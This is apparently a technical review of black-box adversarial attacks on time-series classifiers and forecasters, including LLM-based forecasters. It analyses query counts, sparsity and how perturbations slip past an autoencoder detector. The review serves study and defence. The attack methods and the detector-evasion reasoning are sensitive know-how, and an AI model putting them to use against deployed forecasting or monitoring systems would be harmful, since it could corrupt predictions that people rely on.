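Poor gradient estimates probably don't explain the attack's low success rate on recurrent networks, since PGD had exact gradients and did slightly worse. It may be harder to make these networks predict a chosen label. Wang and colleagues also saw recurrent networks as a problem for gradient-based attacks. Their attack, TSFool, builds a simplified model from the classifier's outputs and uses it to find vulnerable series.

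PGD's results are suspiciously low on the other models too. On the CNN, it succeeded 58% of the time while two black-box attacks reached 100%. An attacker with gradients can do everything a black-box attacker can, so Ding and colleagues probably ran PGD with too few iterations or poor settings.

The difference in detection is much larger. The detection rate apparently covers failed attacks as well as successful ones, because the percentages correspond to whole numbers of the 88 recordings. A failed attack that changed very little could therefore lower the rate. But the detector flagged only 63 of the 440 BlackTreeS attempts, so it caught at most a quarter of the 253 that succeeded.

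The average success rate was higher on the other two datasets, at 70.3% on Climate, which has three classes, and 93.8% on Eye, which has two. The number of classes may explain part of the difference, because the attack has to produce the particular wrong label the attacker wants, which is the only wrong label when there are two classes but one of seven when there are eight.

Ding and colleagues also replaced the tree search with a random choice of the same number of positions:

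| Dataset | Tree search: success | Tree search: detected | Random positions: success | Random positions: detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UWave | 57.5% | 14.3% | 27.5% | 49.8% |
| Climate | 70.3% | 21.0% | 50.3% | 55.0% |
| Eye | 93.8% | 22.0% | 82.3% | 53.5% |

The choice of position matters, especially on UWave, where it doubled the success rate. Both versions altered the same number of positions, but the detector flagged the random version 2.5 to 3.5 times as often. Changing few positions therefore isn't enough to hide an attack from this detector. The random version may have needed larger changes, or more rounds, to have any effect.

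### Does changing fewer steps make the attack better?

Ding and colleagues chose a sparse attack because their detector responds to the ℓ2 size of the perturbation. On UWave, they found that ‖δ‖₂ had to stay below about 0.08 to avoid detection. They calculated that under this limit a dense attack could change each value by less than 0.0001 on average, while an attack on 1/50 of the positions could change each attacked value by 0.005, 50 times as much.

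This calculation treats the ℓ2 norm as if it were a sum of absolute changes. If n values all change by the same amount, that amount is ‖δ‖₂/√n. A norm of 0.08 therefore allows changes of about 0.0026 when spread over all 945 values, and about 0.018 when concentrated in 1/50 of them. The typical change grows by a factor of √50, or about 7, rather than 50.

In a linear model, the best dense perturbation shifts the output at least as much as the best sparse one with the same ℓ2 norm, even though the sparse one changes individual values more. Sparsity can still help a black-box attacker, because finding the best dense perturbation requires an accurate gradient. On UWave, a joint estimate of the gradient from about 245 queries would achieve only about 45% of the best dense shift. A BlackTreeS round with the same number of queries gives accurate derivatives for 60 values, 6% of the total. Perturbing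 only those values would shift the output more than using the joint estimate if they accounted for more than about 20% of the sum of squared derivatives.

Ding and colleagues similarly argue that an ℓ2 penalty alone could in principle lead the attack to concentrate on important positions, but that inaccurate gradients and local optima make this difficult in practice. They also report that adding an ℓ2 constraint to a dense attack lowered its success rate on UWave from 48.7% to 18.5%. BlackTreeS's success is more impressive in comparison because it kept most of its attacks hidden without such a large loss.

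The comparison with AutoZOOM is less fair, because a shared amplitude cap gives dense attacks a much larger ℓ2 norm. Changing all 945 values by 0.3 gives a norm of 9.2, compared with 3.0 for changing 100 values and 5.2 for changing 100 time steps in all three channels. For this reason alone, a detector that measures ℓ2 error will tend to detect the sparse attack less often.

Either attack would have to stay well below the cap to meet the 0.08 limit, because changing a single value by 0.3 already gives a norm nearly four times the limit. The successful BlackTreeS perturbations must therefore have been tiny, or the limit must have been less strict than Ding and colleagues suggest. They don't report the norms needed to tell which.

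The detector also stayed the same throughout, whereas a defender who expected sparse attacks could look for the largest error at any one step or train on examples of such attacks. Other detectors may rank sparse and dense attacks in the opposite order. Ding and colleagues report no false-alarm rate, so it isn't clear how many ordinary recordings the autoencoder would flag.

BlackTreeS can alter more than a few time steps. Each Climate series has 200 steps and one channel, so the limit of 100 positions allows changes to half the series. These positions can be scattered, so the results provide little evidence of what an attacker could do with one brief period of access.

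### Sparse attacks on multichannel series

In 2022, Shen, Yao and colleagues, in *Query-Efficient and Imperceptible Attacks on Multivariate Time Series DNN Models*, adapted an image attack called ZOO. It estimates one derivative at a time from two queries:

[f(X + he) − f(X − he)] / 2h,

where f measures how far the attack is from success, e selects a single value and h is the size of the test change. ZOO normally uses h = 0.0001. Shen and colleagues found that the estimate was then often exactly zero, which told the attacker nothing. In tests on ten combinations of datasets and models, larger values of h usually produced much higher success rates.

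With a large h, the estimate is the average slope over a wide interval instead of the gradient at a point, which can help the attack. For example, the max-pooling loss max(u, 5v − 1) has zero gradient with respect to v when u = 0.5 and v = 0.2. Testing v with h = 0.3 shows that increasing v to 0.5 raises the loss from 0.5 to 1.5.

Shen and colleagues propose three improvements to ZOO:

- Ada-ZOO starts with a large h and reduces it when the estimate is zero. Their example starts at 6, although the settings they list for the main tests start at 0.1.
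- ZOO-L0 first finds a successful perturbation, then resets the smallest change to zero and adjusts the rest. It repeats this until the attack fails or the ℓ2 norm grows by more than 10%.
- ZOO-MWU gives each value a weight and spends its queries on those with the highest weights. When attacking many series, it also favours values that mattered in earlier successful attacks on the same model.

They tested these methods on speech, brain recordings, human activity and driving data, with a maximum of 2,000 queries per attack. Each attack aimed for a particular wrong label:

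| Attack | Average success | Reduction in queries compared with ZOO | Reduction in altered values compared with ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | 50% | – | – |
| Ada-ZOO | 72% | 25% | 29% |
| ZOO-L0 | 71% | 15% | 38% |
| ZOO-MWU | 74% | 11% | 33% |
| All three combined | 76% | 29% | 64% |

AutoZOOM, the joint method that came second on UWave, succeeded 60% of the time. It did better than the original ZOO but worse than Ada-ZOO. Both ZOO methods estimate each derivative separately, but Ada-ZOO uses a better test change, h. Choosing a suitable test change therefore seems to matter at least as much as testing values one by one.

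The reductions in altered values are relative to ZOO, so if ZOO changed every value in a series, the combined attack would still change 36% of them. The reductions are also in single values, not time steps. The averages weight all ten combinations equally, although the brain recordings, used in three of them, supplied only 126 attacks, compared with 11,000 for speech.

BlackTreeS starts with an unaltered series and alters more time steps until the attack works, while ZOO-L0 starts with a working attack and removes changes one at a time. ZOO-L0 must optimise again after each removal, and the final set of altered time steps depends on the original perturbation, much as in Carlini and Wagner's ℓ0 attack on images. No published comparison shows which approach alters fewer time steps with the same number of queries.

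### Random search and more recent attacks

An attacker can avoid estimating gradients. *Score-Based Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Time Series Using Simulated Annealing Classification* (Liu and Luo, 2024) begins by changing every value by +ε or −ε at random. At each iteration, the attack chooses a run of consecutive steps and draws new signs for it. The run is initially 5% of the series and becomes shorter as the search continues. The attack keeps the new signs if they make the model less confident in its original label, and sometimes even if they don't, which helps the search escape local optima.

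On a dataset of leaf outlines, with perturbations capped at 0.05, the attack changed the label of 40% of the series. Successful attacks took an average of 429 queries and a median of 187. With a cap of 0.15, more than half of the successful attacks on two other datasets took four queries or fewer, so almost any random perturbation of that size was enough.

These perturbations are dense, even though each update affects a single run. Liu and Luo compare their 100% success rate on UWave with the 100% that Ding and colleagues reported, but that figure comes from the CNN, the easiest of the five models to attack. The two studies also used different classifiers, and Liu and Luo counted any wrong label as a success, while Ding and colleagues required a particular one.

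Liu and Luo also mention TSadv, a 2022 black-box attack with local perturbations. It uses differential evolution, which keeps a collection of candidate solutions, combines them to make new ones and retains those that score better.

BlackTreeS has worked fairly well against transformers, a newer type of classifier. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (ICML 2026) tests it on one, with the amplitude of changes capped at 10% of each series' range. In one set of tests, BlackTreeS produced the chosen label for 93.4% of heart recordings, compared with 94.6% for PGD. On three synthetic datasets, its success rates were 74.0%, 51.8% and 76.5%, compared with 84.6%, 50.2% and 74.5% for PGD. But the researchers let the number of candidate positions range from a tenth of the series to all of it and chose the best setting on separate data, so the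 results are stronger evidence for the search method than for sparse attacks.

Other recent work avoids most queries by preparing the attack in advance. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial sample generation method for time-series data*, trained a generator that produces an altered series in 0.027 seconds on average. On 9 of 21 datasets, at least 25% of its attacks succeeded against a different model. Ding and colleagues had much less success with a related approach, attacking a substitute model trained to imitate the target. This worked only 10.9% of the time on average. Kroll's comparison of self-supervised models, *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in Time-Series Classification* (2025), includes a universal black-box attack, which uses the same perturbation for many series. Zhang and colleagues and *TSFAdv* apply query-based methods to forecasters.

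An attacker limited to one unbroken run of time steps could use fewer of these queries. For a single-channel series of 128 steps, 129 queries give all the derivatives, and adding up their absolute values within each run ranks all 117 possible runs of 12 steps without further queries. Each later gradient needs only 13 queries, because the attacker can ignore everything outside the run. Making 20 updates on each of the five highest-ranked runs would take 1,300 queries, for a total of about 1,430. Making 100 updates to the whole series would take 12,900.

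Raising and then lowering each whole run by ε, to catch any that respond only to large changes, would take another 234 queries.

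## How few altered values does it take to mislead a forecaster?

The smallest number of altered values that misleads a forecaster depends on how far the attacker needs to move the forecast, because a forecaster outputs numbers and almost any change to its input moves them a little. A classifier's label either changes or doesn't, so the attacker only needs to find the fewest altered steps that change it.

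Suppose a linear forecaster multiplies the last eight values by the weights from the earlier linear example,

w = (0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.8, 0.7)

and adds up the products. Under an amplitude cap of ε, altering step 3 alone can move the forecast by 0.9ε. To move it by 2ε, an attacker must alter three scattered steps (3, 7 and 8) or five consecutive ones (3 to 7). A paper that reports an attack success rate for a forecaster has to choose a threshold of this kind.

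### Attacking before the truth is known

A forecaster's correct answer doesn't exist yet at the time of the attack, whereas a classifier's input usually already has a correct label, even if the attacker doesn't know it. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts a share price five minutes ahead. At 10:00, nobody knows the price at 10:05, but standard attacks such as PGD need it to calculate the model's error.

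The usual substitute is the model's own forecast for the unaltered series, ŷ = f(X). The attacker looks for the perturbation δ that maximises

L(f(X + δ), ŷ),

where L measures the distance between two forecasts. If the model is accurate, moving the forecast away from ŷ also moves it away from the truth. If it isn't, the attack can accidentally improve the forecast.

Suppose the model forecasts 100 and the true value is 104. An attack that moves the forecast by 3 produces either 97, with an error of 7, or 103, with an error of 1. An attacker who knew the true value would choose 97. If the attacker doesn't know it and is equally likely to move the forecast either way, the average absolute error stays at 4, but the average squared error rises from 16 to 25. An attack is certain to make a forecast worse only if it moves the forecast by more than twice the original error.

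Using ŷ also creates a problem for attacks that follow gradients. Before the attacker changes anything, f(X + δ) equals ŷ, so the squared distance between them is at its minimum of zero, where its gradient is also zero. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step, therefore has no direction to follow. An attacker can avoid this by starting from a small random change, as PGD usually does, or by choosing a target and moving the forecast toward it. Liu, Jiang and colleagues consider targeted attacks more effective against forecasters because a target gives the search a specific direction.

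### Searching for a few values with nVITA

In *Targeted Attacks on Time Series Forecasting*, Chen, Dost and colleagues (2023) introduced nVITA, a black-box attack that encodes a perturbation as n triples, each specifying a time step, a channel and the change to make there. When n is greater than one, the changes are scattered across the series.

nVITA chooses all 3n numbers together using differential evolution, as TSadv does against classifiers. The search works as follows:

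1. Create a collection of random candidate perturbations and query the forecaster with each one.
2. Make a new candidate by taking an existing one and adding a scaled difference between two others.
3. Mix some of the new candidate's numbers with those of an older candidate.
4. Query the forecaster with the result, and keep it if it does better than the older candidate.
5. Repeat until the candidates stop improving or the search reaches its limit.

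According to Xiao and colleagues, an untargeted nVITA attack scores candidates by the squared error of the forecast, and a targeted one scores them by the forecast's absolute distance from the target. Since the method uses only the model's outputs, it also works on models without gradients, such as collections of decision trees.

The search can take many queries. Xiao and colleagues ran it with a population size of 15 for up to 60 iterations. If 15 is the total number of candidates, each attack takes at most 15 × 61 = 915 queries, including the initial round. But SciPy, a widely used software library, multiplies the population size by the number of unknowns. Under that convention, an attack on one value, which has three unknowns, would use 45 candidates and up to 2,745 queries, and an attack on five values would use up to 13,725 queries. Xiao and colleagues call nVITA's query use high and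 mention thousands of iterations, but give no exact counts.

If an attacker alters only one value, a simpler search might need fewer queries. A window with 96 time steps and three channels has 288 values, so trying +ε and −ε at each takes 576 queries. This would find the best attack on any linear forecaster, and probably a good one on many others. With two values, there are 165,312 combinations, so a method like differential evolution becomes much more useful. Zhang and colleagues attacked time-series foundation models with SimBA, a simpler random search that can test one time step at a time and keep the changes that help.

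### What one altered value can do

Chen and colleagues found that nVITA and two dense white-box attacks were all effective against forecasting models of the time. Xiao and colleagues later tested nVITA with n = 1 on four datasets: German electricity consumption, New Zealand temperatures, the exchange rate between the US dollar and the Chinese yuan, and the price of an oil-linked investment. They measured error with the root relative squared error,

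RSE = √(Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²) / √(Σᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)²),

where y is the true value, ŷ is the forecast and ȳ is the average true value. An RSE of 1 is no better than always predicting the average. The table gives the average over three neural networks (a CNN, a GRU and an LSTM), with the larger of the two caps for which Xiao and colleagues list results:

| Dataset | No attack | nVITA, one value | FGSM, every value |
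|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.563 | 0.863 | 1.139 |
| Temperature | 0.325 | 0.459 | 1.113 |
| Exchange rate | 0.065 | 0.068 | 0.100 |
| Oil | 0.054 | 0.055 | 0.079 |

Altering one value raised the error by 53% on electricity and 41% on temperature, but by only 4% on the exchange rate and 2% on oil. The increase was about half of what FGSM achieved by changing every value on electricity, and about a sixth on temperature. The electricity models may have relied heavily on one recent reading, while the temperature models could use nine channels.

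The small effects on the exchange rate and oil probably have more to do with ε, the cap on how far each value can move. Xiao and colleagues set ε to β times an average range, with β = 0.2 in the table. They seem to average the ranges of many short windows rather than use the range of the whole dataset. An exchange rate drifts slowly, so it varies little within a window, and 20% of that variation is tiny compared with its movements over the full dataset. Even FGSM, which moved every input value by the full ε, left the forecasts fairly accurate.

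With β = 0.05, one altered value raised the error by about 9% on the electricity and temperature datasets and had almost no effect on the other two. A percentage increase in error is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the cap and the range it refers to.

A live attacker might do less damage than these figures suggest, because they wouldn't yet know the true value being forecast. Xiao and colleagues' formula for FGSM uses that value, y, to find the direction that increases the error. nVITA's search may also have used it, to measure the error of each forecast.

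### Learning to imitate the search

Xiao and colleagues contribute a neural network that imitates nVITA. They first run nVITA on a set of windows and record where it changed each one and by how much. They then train a small convolutional network to predict both from the original series. One output scores each time step's sensitivity, and another gives the change to make there. To attack a new window, the network adds the predicted change to the highest-scoring step, without querying the forecaster.

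In the main tests, the network learned from 100 nVITA examples and attacked 150 other windows. The table shows the same average RSE as before, again with β = 0.2. In the last column, the researchers multiplied the network's predicted changes by 1.75:

| Dataset | No attack | nVITA | Learned attack | Learned attack × 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.563 | 0.863 | 0.661 | 0.826 |
| Temperature | 0.325 | 0.459 | 0.370 | 0.433 |
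| Exchange rate | 0.065 | 0.068 | 0.067 | 0.072 |
| Oil | 0.054 | 0.055 | 0.054 | 0.055 |

On the two datasets where nVITA had much effect, the learned attack increased the error only about a third as much as nVITA did. Multiplying the learned attack's changes by 1.75 removed most of the difference, but could push a change well past the limit imposed on nVITA.

Even without the multiplier, the printed formula doesn't clip the network's predictions to the cap. This could explain an odd result for the exchange rate with β = 0.05. The learned attack on the CNN raised the RSE from 0.081 to 0.095 by changing one value, while FGSM reached only 0.092 by changing all of them. Within the same cap, the best dense attack is at least as strong as any attack on one value, so either FGSM was far from the best dense attack or the learned change exceeded the cap.

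The network often chose a different time step from nVITA, and on the exchange rate and oil data it picked the same step at most 20% of the time. But when no single change has much effect, many steps are almost equally good, and nVITA's own choice may be close to arbitrary. Its choices would then be hard to learn, and picking a different step would weaken the attack only slightly.

The learned attack sends no queries once the network is trained, but nVITA must first produce the training examples. If each search takes 915 queries, 100 examples take 91,500. The learned attack therefore saves no queries for someone who wants to attack fewer than 100 windows. For the 250 windows in the experiment, it needs 100 searches instead of 250, or 60% fewer. For 10,000 windows it would need 99% fewer, provided the later windows resemble the ones in the training set.

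Once trained, the learned attack is also faster, taking less than a second per window, while nVITA took an average of 3.5 seconds on electricity and up to 16 seconds on oil. The difference would matter if a new reading arrived every few seconds, but not for forecasts of daily electricity use.

### Limiting the number of time steps

nVITA limits the number of single values. *Temporally Sparse Attack for Fooling Large Language Models in Time Series Forecasting*, presented at a workshop of the ICLR conference in 2025, limits the number of time steps. It treats the attack as a cardinality-constrained optimisation problem, which means finding the perturbation that does the most damage while altering at most k steps. For a window of 96 steps and a limit of 10%, k is 9. There are about 1.3 × 10¹² ways to choose nine scattered steps out of 96, so the attack needs a shortcut.

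The shortcut is based on subspace pursuit, a method from signal processing for explaining a set of measurements with only k components. In its original form, subspace pursuit works as follows:

1. Choose the k components that best match the measurements.
2. Work out what these components fail to explain, and add the k unused components that best match the remainder.
3. Find the best values for all 2k components together.
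4. Keep the k components with the largest values and find their best values again.
5. Repeat until the remainder stops shrinking.

In an attack, the components are time steps, and the remainder is the gap between the current forecast and the one the attacker wants. With k = 9, the method would consider up to 18 steps at once before discarding half of them.

PGD₀ tends to get stuck on its early choices of time steps, whereas subspace pursuit gives new and old time steps their best values before choosing which to keep. Subspace pursuit has been proven to find the right components for suitable linear measurements. A forecaster built on a language model isn't linear, so the proof doesn't apply, and the method may miss the best set of time steps.

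Changing 10% of the input significantly worsened forecasts on diverse datasets. The attacks targeted three forecasters: Time-LLM, which adapts a language model to forecasting; TimeGPT, a commercial forecaster; and LLMTime, which writes the series out as text for a language model to continue. The LLMTime tests used GPT-3.5, GPT-4, LLaMa and Mistral. These models are now several generations old, and TimeGPT learned from time series rather than text, so not all of the results are about language models in the usual sense.

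Unlike ordinary neural networks, language models usually choose their words or digits partly at random, so two identical queries can return different forecasts. If the forecast moves after an attacker slightly changes one reading, the change may not be the cause. Averaging the forecasts from repeated queries reduces this noise but requires more queries.

### A dense attack that uses two queries

The same research group had already developed a dense attack on these forecasters, directional gradient approximation (DGA). The group's project page, *Attack LLMs in TS*, describes both attacks as black-box. DGA also works without the training data or the true future values.

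DGA chooses a target forecast 𝒴 made of random noise, then adds a small random change θ to the whole series and checks whether the forecast moves closer to 𝒴. If d(X) is the distance between the forecast for X and the target, the estimated gradient at step t is

g(t) = [d(X + θ) − d(X)] / θ(t),

and the altered series is X + ε · sign(g).

The numerator is a single number shared by every time step, so it can only keep all the signs of θ or reverse all of them. As printed, DGA therefore adds either a random pattern of +ε and −ε or its exact opposite, and both perturbations are dense. The example code for TimeGPT does the same, with one query for X + θ and one for X.

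It also seems to choose the wrong one. Suppose θ moves the forecast closer to the target. The numerator is then negative, so every sign in g is the opposite of the sign in θ, and the attack adds the opposite of the pattern that helped. For small changes, this moves the forecast away from the target. To approach the target, the attacker would have to subtract ε · sign(g) instead. Since the target is random noise, moving away from it may still ruin the forecast.

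On a linear forecaster with a single output, the two patterns would shift the forecast by the same amount in opposite directions. Choosing between them would change only the direction of the error, so DGA would do no better than random ±ε noise. However, Liu, Jiang and colleagues report that DGA did much more damage than Gaussian noise of the same intensity across five datasets. This could be because the models are nonlinear, because ±ε and Gaussian noise have different effects, or because the experiments used a different version of the attack from the printed one.

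They also found that DGA increased error more for TimeGPT and for LLMTime with GPT-4 than for iTransformer and TimesNet, two forecasters not built on language models. If DGA is close to random noise, this comparison mainly tests sensitivity to fast jitter, and a stronger attack might rank the models differently.

A sparse attack can also easily match a weak dense attack. Suppose a linear forecaster gives 96 steps equal weight. The best dense attack moves every step in the right direction. A random sign pattern achieves only about 8% of that shift on average, because most of the changes cancel. Nine changes, all in the right direction, achieve 9.4%, and well-chosen ones can do much better if the weights are unequal. So even if a sparse attack does as much damage as DGA, the other 90% of the steps may still be important.

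### Moving one forecast through other series

Unlike all these attacks, the indirect attack of Liu, Park and colleagues can't change the history of the series whose forecast it is meant to spoil. It targets forecasters that predict several related series together, and it alters some of those series to distort the forecast for another. In one example, changes to the history of series 5 distort the forecast for series 1, whose own history stays intact.

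The attacker chooses a target value, y*, and solves

minimise ‖E[forecast | X + δ] − y*‖²

subject to

- |δ(t, i)| ≤ ε for every time step t and series i;
- δ(t, i) = 0 at every t if i is a series the attacker wants to mislead;
- at most κ series have any nonzero change.

E is the average over the model's predictions, since the model outputs a range of possible futures instead of a single number.

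The last condition limits how many series the attacker may alter, but not how many time steps. With κ = 1, the attacker may change all 96 steps of one series, so k = 96. Changing nine series at one time step would alter only nine values, with k = 1, but it would violate the condition unless κ is at least 9.

Liu, Park and colleagues solve the problem in two ways. The simpler method runs PGD on all the series the attacker may alter and adds up the absolute changes in each. It then keeps the changes to the κ series with the largest totals and undoes the rest, without optimising the remaining changes again.

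The other version gives each series a probability of being altered, and learns these probabilities together with the size of the changes. A random draw then decides which series to alter. The average number of altered series stays at or below κ, but a single draw can exceed it. For example, if ten series each have a 50% chance but the attacker isn't allowed to alter one of them, a draw alters more than five series about a quarter of the time. The changes come from a Gaussian distribution, and the printed procedure lists the size cap as a condition but has no step that clips the changes to it.

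The tests used DeepVAR, a recurrent neural network, with ten series at a time. On the electricity and taxi datasets, the model took 96 steps as input and forecast the next 24. The attack aimed to halve or double the model's own forecast for one series at the last forecast step, and the researchers reported whichever target produced the larger error. The cap was very loose, at half the largest value in the past observations.

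They measured error with the weighted quantile loss, which scores a range of predicted outcomes. If a model predicts a single number, the averaged loss is simply the absolute error divided by the true value, so 0.29 corresponds to an error of about 29%. The table shows this loss for the undefended model:

| Limit on altered series, κ | Electricity, ranked series | Electricity, random draw | Taxi, ranked series | Taxi, random draw |
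|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.285 | 0.291 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| 1 | 0.341 | 0.436 | 1.32 | 1.46 |
| 3 | 0.456 | 0.725 | 1.64 | 1.57 |
| 5 | 0.577 | 0.914 | 2.03 | 1.91 |
| 9 | 0.828 | 1.032 | 2.56 | 2.48 |

On the electricity data, altering one other series raised the loss by 20% with the ranking method and 50% with the random draw. Altering five raised it by 102% and 214%, respectively. Liu, Park and colleagues conclude that the random draw is generally stronger, but on the taxi data it did slightly worse than the ranking method when κ was 3 or more.

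The results for κ = 1 are uncertain. On electricity data, the ranking method raised the loss from 0.285 to 0.341, but the published error bars are 0.17 and 0.21. On road traffic data, where the attack targeted two series and the last two steps, altering one or three other series with the ranking method slightly lowered the loss. The attack pushes the model's forecast towards a multiple of its original value, which can move a poor forecast closer to the truth. Dropping most of PGD's changes without further optimisation may also have made the attack too weak.

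An attacker can do more damage with a model of how the series affect one another. In another test, the researchers computed changes to series 5 using a model that forecasts each series separately, then gave the altered history to DeepVAR. The loss for series 1 rose from 0.288 to 0.322. When they computed the changes to series 5 on DeepVAR itself, the loss rose to 0.390, three times the increase.

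An indirect attack suits someone who can't reach the target's data but has long access to something related, such as a trader who can move the price of a thinly traded share. It doesn't suit someone with only brief access to a sensor. Modelling that attacker would require limiting k as well as κ. The nine other series could then matter more, because the attacker could change all of them in the same few steps.

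### Comparing the attacks

INTARG, an attack by Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues, alters data as they arrive. It raised the forecast error to as much as 2.42 times its original level while altering fewer than 10% of time steps. This is a share of the whole data stream, whereas the 10% in the temporally sparse attack is a share of the input to one forecast. If the steps INTARG alters cluster together, some input windows may contain dozens of them and others none.

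The table uses the β = 0.2 results for nVITA and its imitation, and the ranking method for the indirect attack:

| Attack | What it limits | Are the altered steps adjacent? | Access | Forecasters | Effect on error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nVITA, n = 1 | Single values | Only one step altered | Outputs | CNN, GRU, LSTM | +53% on electricity, +2% on oil |
| Learned imitation of nVITA | Single values | Only one step altered | 100 nVITA examples, then no queries | CNN, GRU, LSTM | +17% on electricity, +1% on oil |
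| Temporally sparse attack | Time steps, about 10% of the input | Not required | Outputs | LLMTime, TimeGPT, Time-LLM | Significantly worse forecasts |
| DGA | Size of each change | All steps altered | Outputs | LLMTime, TimeGPT, Time-LLM and others | Much worse than Gaussian noise |
| Indirect attack | Number of other series | Up to all steps of each altered series | Gradients | DeepVAR | +20% with one series and +102% with five, on electricity |
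| INTARG | Moments of attack, under 10% of the stream | Not required | Gradients | Deep-learning forecasters | Up to 2.42 times the original |

The percentages can't be used to rank the attacks, because the caps, datasets and error measures all differ. Both nVITA and the indirect attack were tested on electricity data, but nVITA was tested on daily German consumption, while the indirect attack was tested on individual customers' hourly consumption with a much looser cap.

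None of the attacks that can alter several steps requires those steps to be consecutive. nVITA could easily add this requirement. To alter k consecutive steps in a single channel, it would search for one starting step and k changes, which makes k + 1 unknowns instead of 3k. An attack on 12 consecutive steps would have 13 unknowns, fewer than the 15 that nVITA needs for five scattered values.

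## Which time steps are most sensitive, and does it depend on the model?

An attacker who can alter only one short run of steps needs to choose a run to which the model is sensitive. For forecasters, and for recurrent classifiers that take their output from the end of the series, this is usually the most recent run. A convolutional classifier that averages over the whole series has no built-in bias toward recent steps, and some transformers are more sensitive to the start.

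The usual measure of sensitivity at step t is the size of the gradient, |∂S/∂x(t)|, where S is a class score or a forecast, but it is less reliable for large changes.

### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network's memory is a hidden state, h, which it updates at each step from the previous state and the new input. If only the final state determines the score, a change at step t has to pass through every later state to have any effect. By the chain rule,

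∂S/∂x(t) = ∂S/∂h(T) × [∂h(T)/∂h(T−1) × … × ∂h(t+1)/∂h(t)] × ∂h(t)/∂x(t).

Each factor in the brackets is a Jacobian, a table of the rates at which the entries of one state change with the entries of the previous state. There are T − t factors, so if each one shrinks a change made at step t, the influence of that step falls exponentially with its distance from the end.

Suppose a series has 128 steps and every Jacobian multiplies a change by 0.9. Under the same amplitude cap, an attack on the last 12 steps then achieves 72% of the shift from an attack on all 128, while an attack on the first 12 achieves almost nothing. If the factor is 0.99, the last 12 steps give 16% and the first 12 give 5%. If all steps had equal weight, both attacks would achieve 9%.

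*Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2019) traces this decay in an LSTM mainly to the forget gate, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of the memory is kept at each step. The gate depends on the input, so the decay varies between series, and a large burst might change the gate itself.

In one experiment, LSTMs were trained to classify artificial series of 100 steps and 100 channels. Each series was random noise, except for a block of raised or lowered values that marked its class. Accuracy was 100% when the block was in the last 30 steps, 98.6% when it was in the middle and 53.4% when it was in the first 30. Guessing would score 50%. The network must have used the block when it was in the middle, yet the gradients there were close to zero, so a small gradient didn't mean that the steps were unimportant.

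Which steps a model is most sensitive to depends on its training as well as its architecture. *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021) repeated these experiments with a training method that discourages the network from relying on inputs with small gradients. The resulting LSTM's gradients identified the informative steps wherever they occurred in the series.

State-space models, a newer family that includes Mamba, also carry a state forward. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, consider updates of the form

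h(t) = A(t) h(t−1) + (a term from the new input),

where A(t) multiplies each entry of the state by a number between 0 and 1. They prove that within one layer, the influence of an input falls at least exponentially with distance. The guaranteed rate depends on the largest multiplier, so the decay can still be slow if that number is close to 1.

Whether recent steps are the most sensitive also depends on which steps' outputs the model uses for its prediction. Wei and colleagues' attack on early video frames worked well against recurrent networks that produced an output for every frame, so a change to an early frame could affect many outputs. If a network averages its outputs over all 128 steps and the Jacobian at each step multiplies a change by 0.9, a step in the middle has about ten times as much influence as the last one.

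### Convolutional networks

Each position in the last layer of a convolutional network depends on a limited stretch of the input, called its receptive field. If the filters move one step at a time, the receptive field's length R is 1 plus the sum of (filter length − 1) over all layers. Two layers with filters of 9 and 5 steps give R = 1 + 8 + 4 = 13.

A run of k altered steps can affect only the positions whose receptive fields overlap it, and there are at most k + R − 1 of these. Many classifiers then apply global average pooling, which averages each feature over all T positions. If D is the largest change in a feature at any one position, its average can change by at most

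D × (k + R − 1) / T.

The CERN classifier described by Fink and colleagues has two convolutional layers, an average over 630 positions, and a final layer that turns the averages into three class scores. If the receptive field were 13 steps, altering 12 adjacent steps would affect at most 24 of the 630 positions, or 3.8%. This count applies to the values that enter the network, after any preprocessing.

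Twelve widely spaced steps could affect 12 × 13 = 156 positions, but they aren't necessarily more damaging than twelve adjacent ones, because several changes to adjacent steps reach the same position and can reinforce one another.

A model can still be vulnerable when only a small share of positions is affected, because D can be large. *PatchGuard* (2020) makes this point about images. A small receptive field ensures that a local change corrupts only a few features, but extreme values in those features can still dominate the average. Capping the input's amplitude limits how extreme those values can become.

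Average pooling gives every position the same weight, so the architecture doesn't make recent steps more influential. If anything, steps in the middle have slightly more influence, because with R = 13 and zeros added beyond the ends of the series, a middle step affects 13 positions and the last step only 7. Which steps are most sensitive depends on the pattern that the filters detect. If a heartbeat occurs 50 steps later, the steps that matter for classifying it also move by about 50. An attack such as BlackTreeS therefore searches each series for influential positions instead of using a fixed location.

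If a convolutional network instead uses only its last position, time steps more than R steps back have no effect on its output. With global maximum pooling, a single position can determine a feature, so one short burst may change many features at once. In a deep network, R may exceed the length of the series. For example, seven layers of three-step filters, with the gaps between filter points doubling from 1 to 64, give R = 255, which makes the bound useless for a 128-step series.

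### Transformers that read patches

Many forecasting transformers divide the input window into patches of P consecutive steps and convert each patch into a list of numbers called a token. A run of k altered steps, where k is between 2 and P, falls inside one patch or straddles two. A 128-step window contains 117 possible runs of 12 steps. With 16-step patches, 40 of these runs fall inside one patch and 77 straddle two. With 32-step patches, 84 fall inside one patch and 33 straddle two. Twelve scattered changes could reach every patch with either patch size.

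When the run falls inside one patch, the attacker can combine all 12 changes to push a single token as far as possible. A run that straddles two patches moves both tokens, but usually moves each one less. Which placement works better depends on the model. The conversion from patch to token may also give more weight to some positions in a patch than to others, so the sensitive steps would recur every P steps.

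The transformer then combines the tokens through attention, which takes a weighted average of information from the tokens. Altering a patch can change both its own contribution and the weight it receives. Attention doesn't necessarily weaken with distance, so early patches don't necessarily matter less. But some forecasting models, including Google's TimesFM, produce the forecast from the last token. The last patch feeds directly into that token, while earlier patches can affect it only through attention.

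### Attacks on six foundation models

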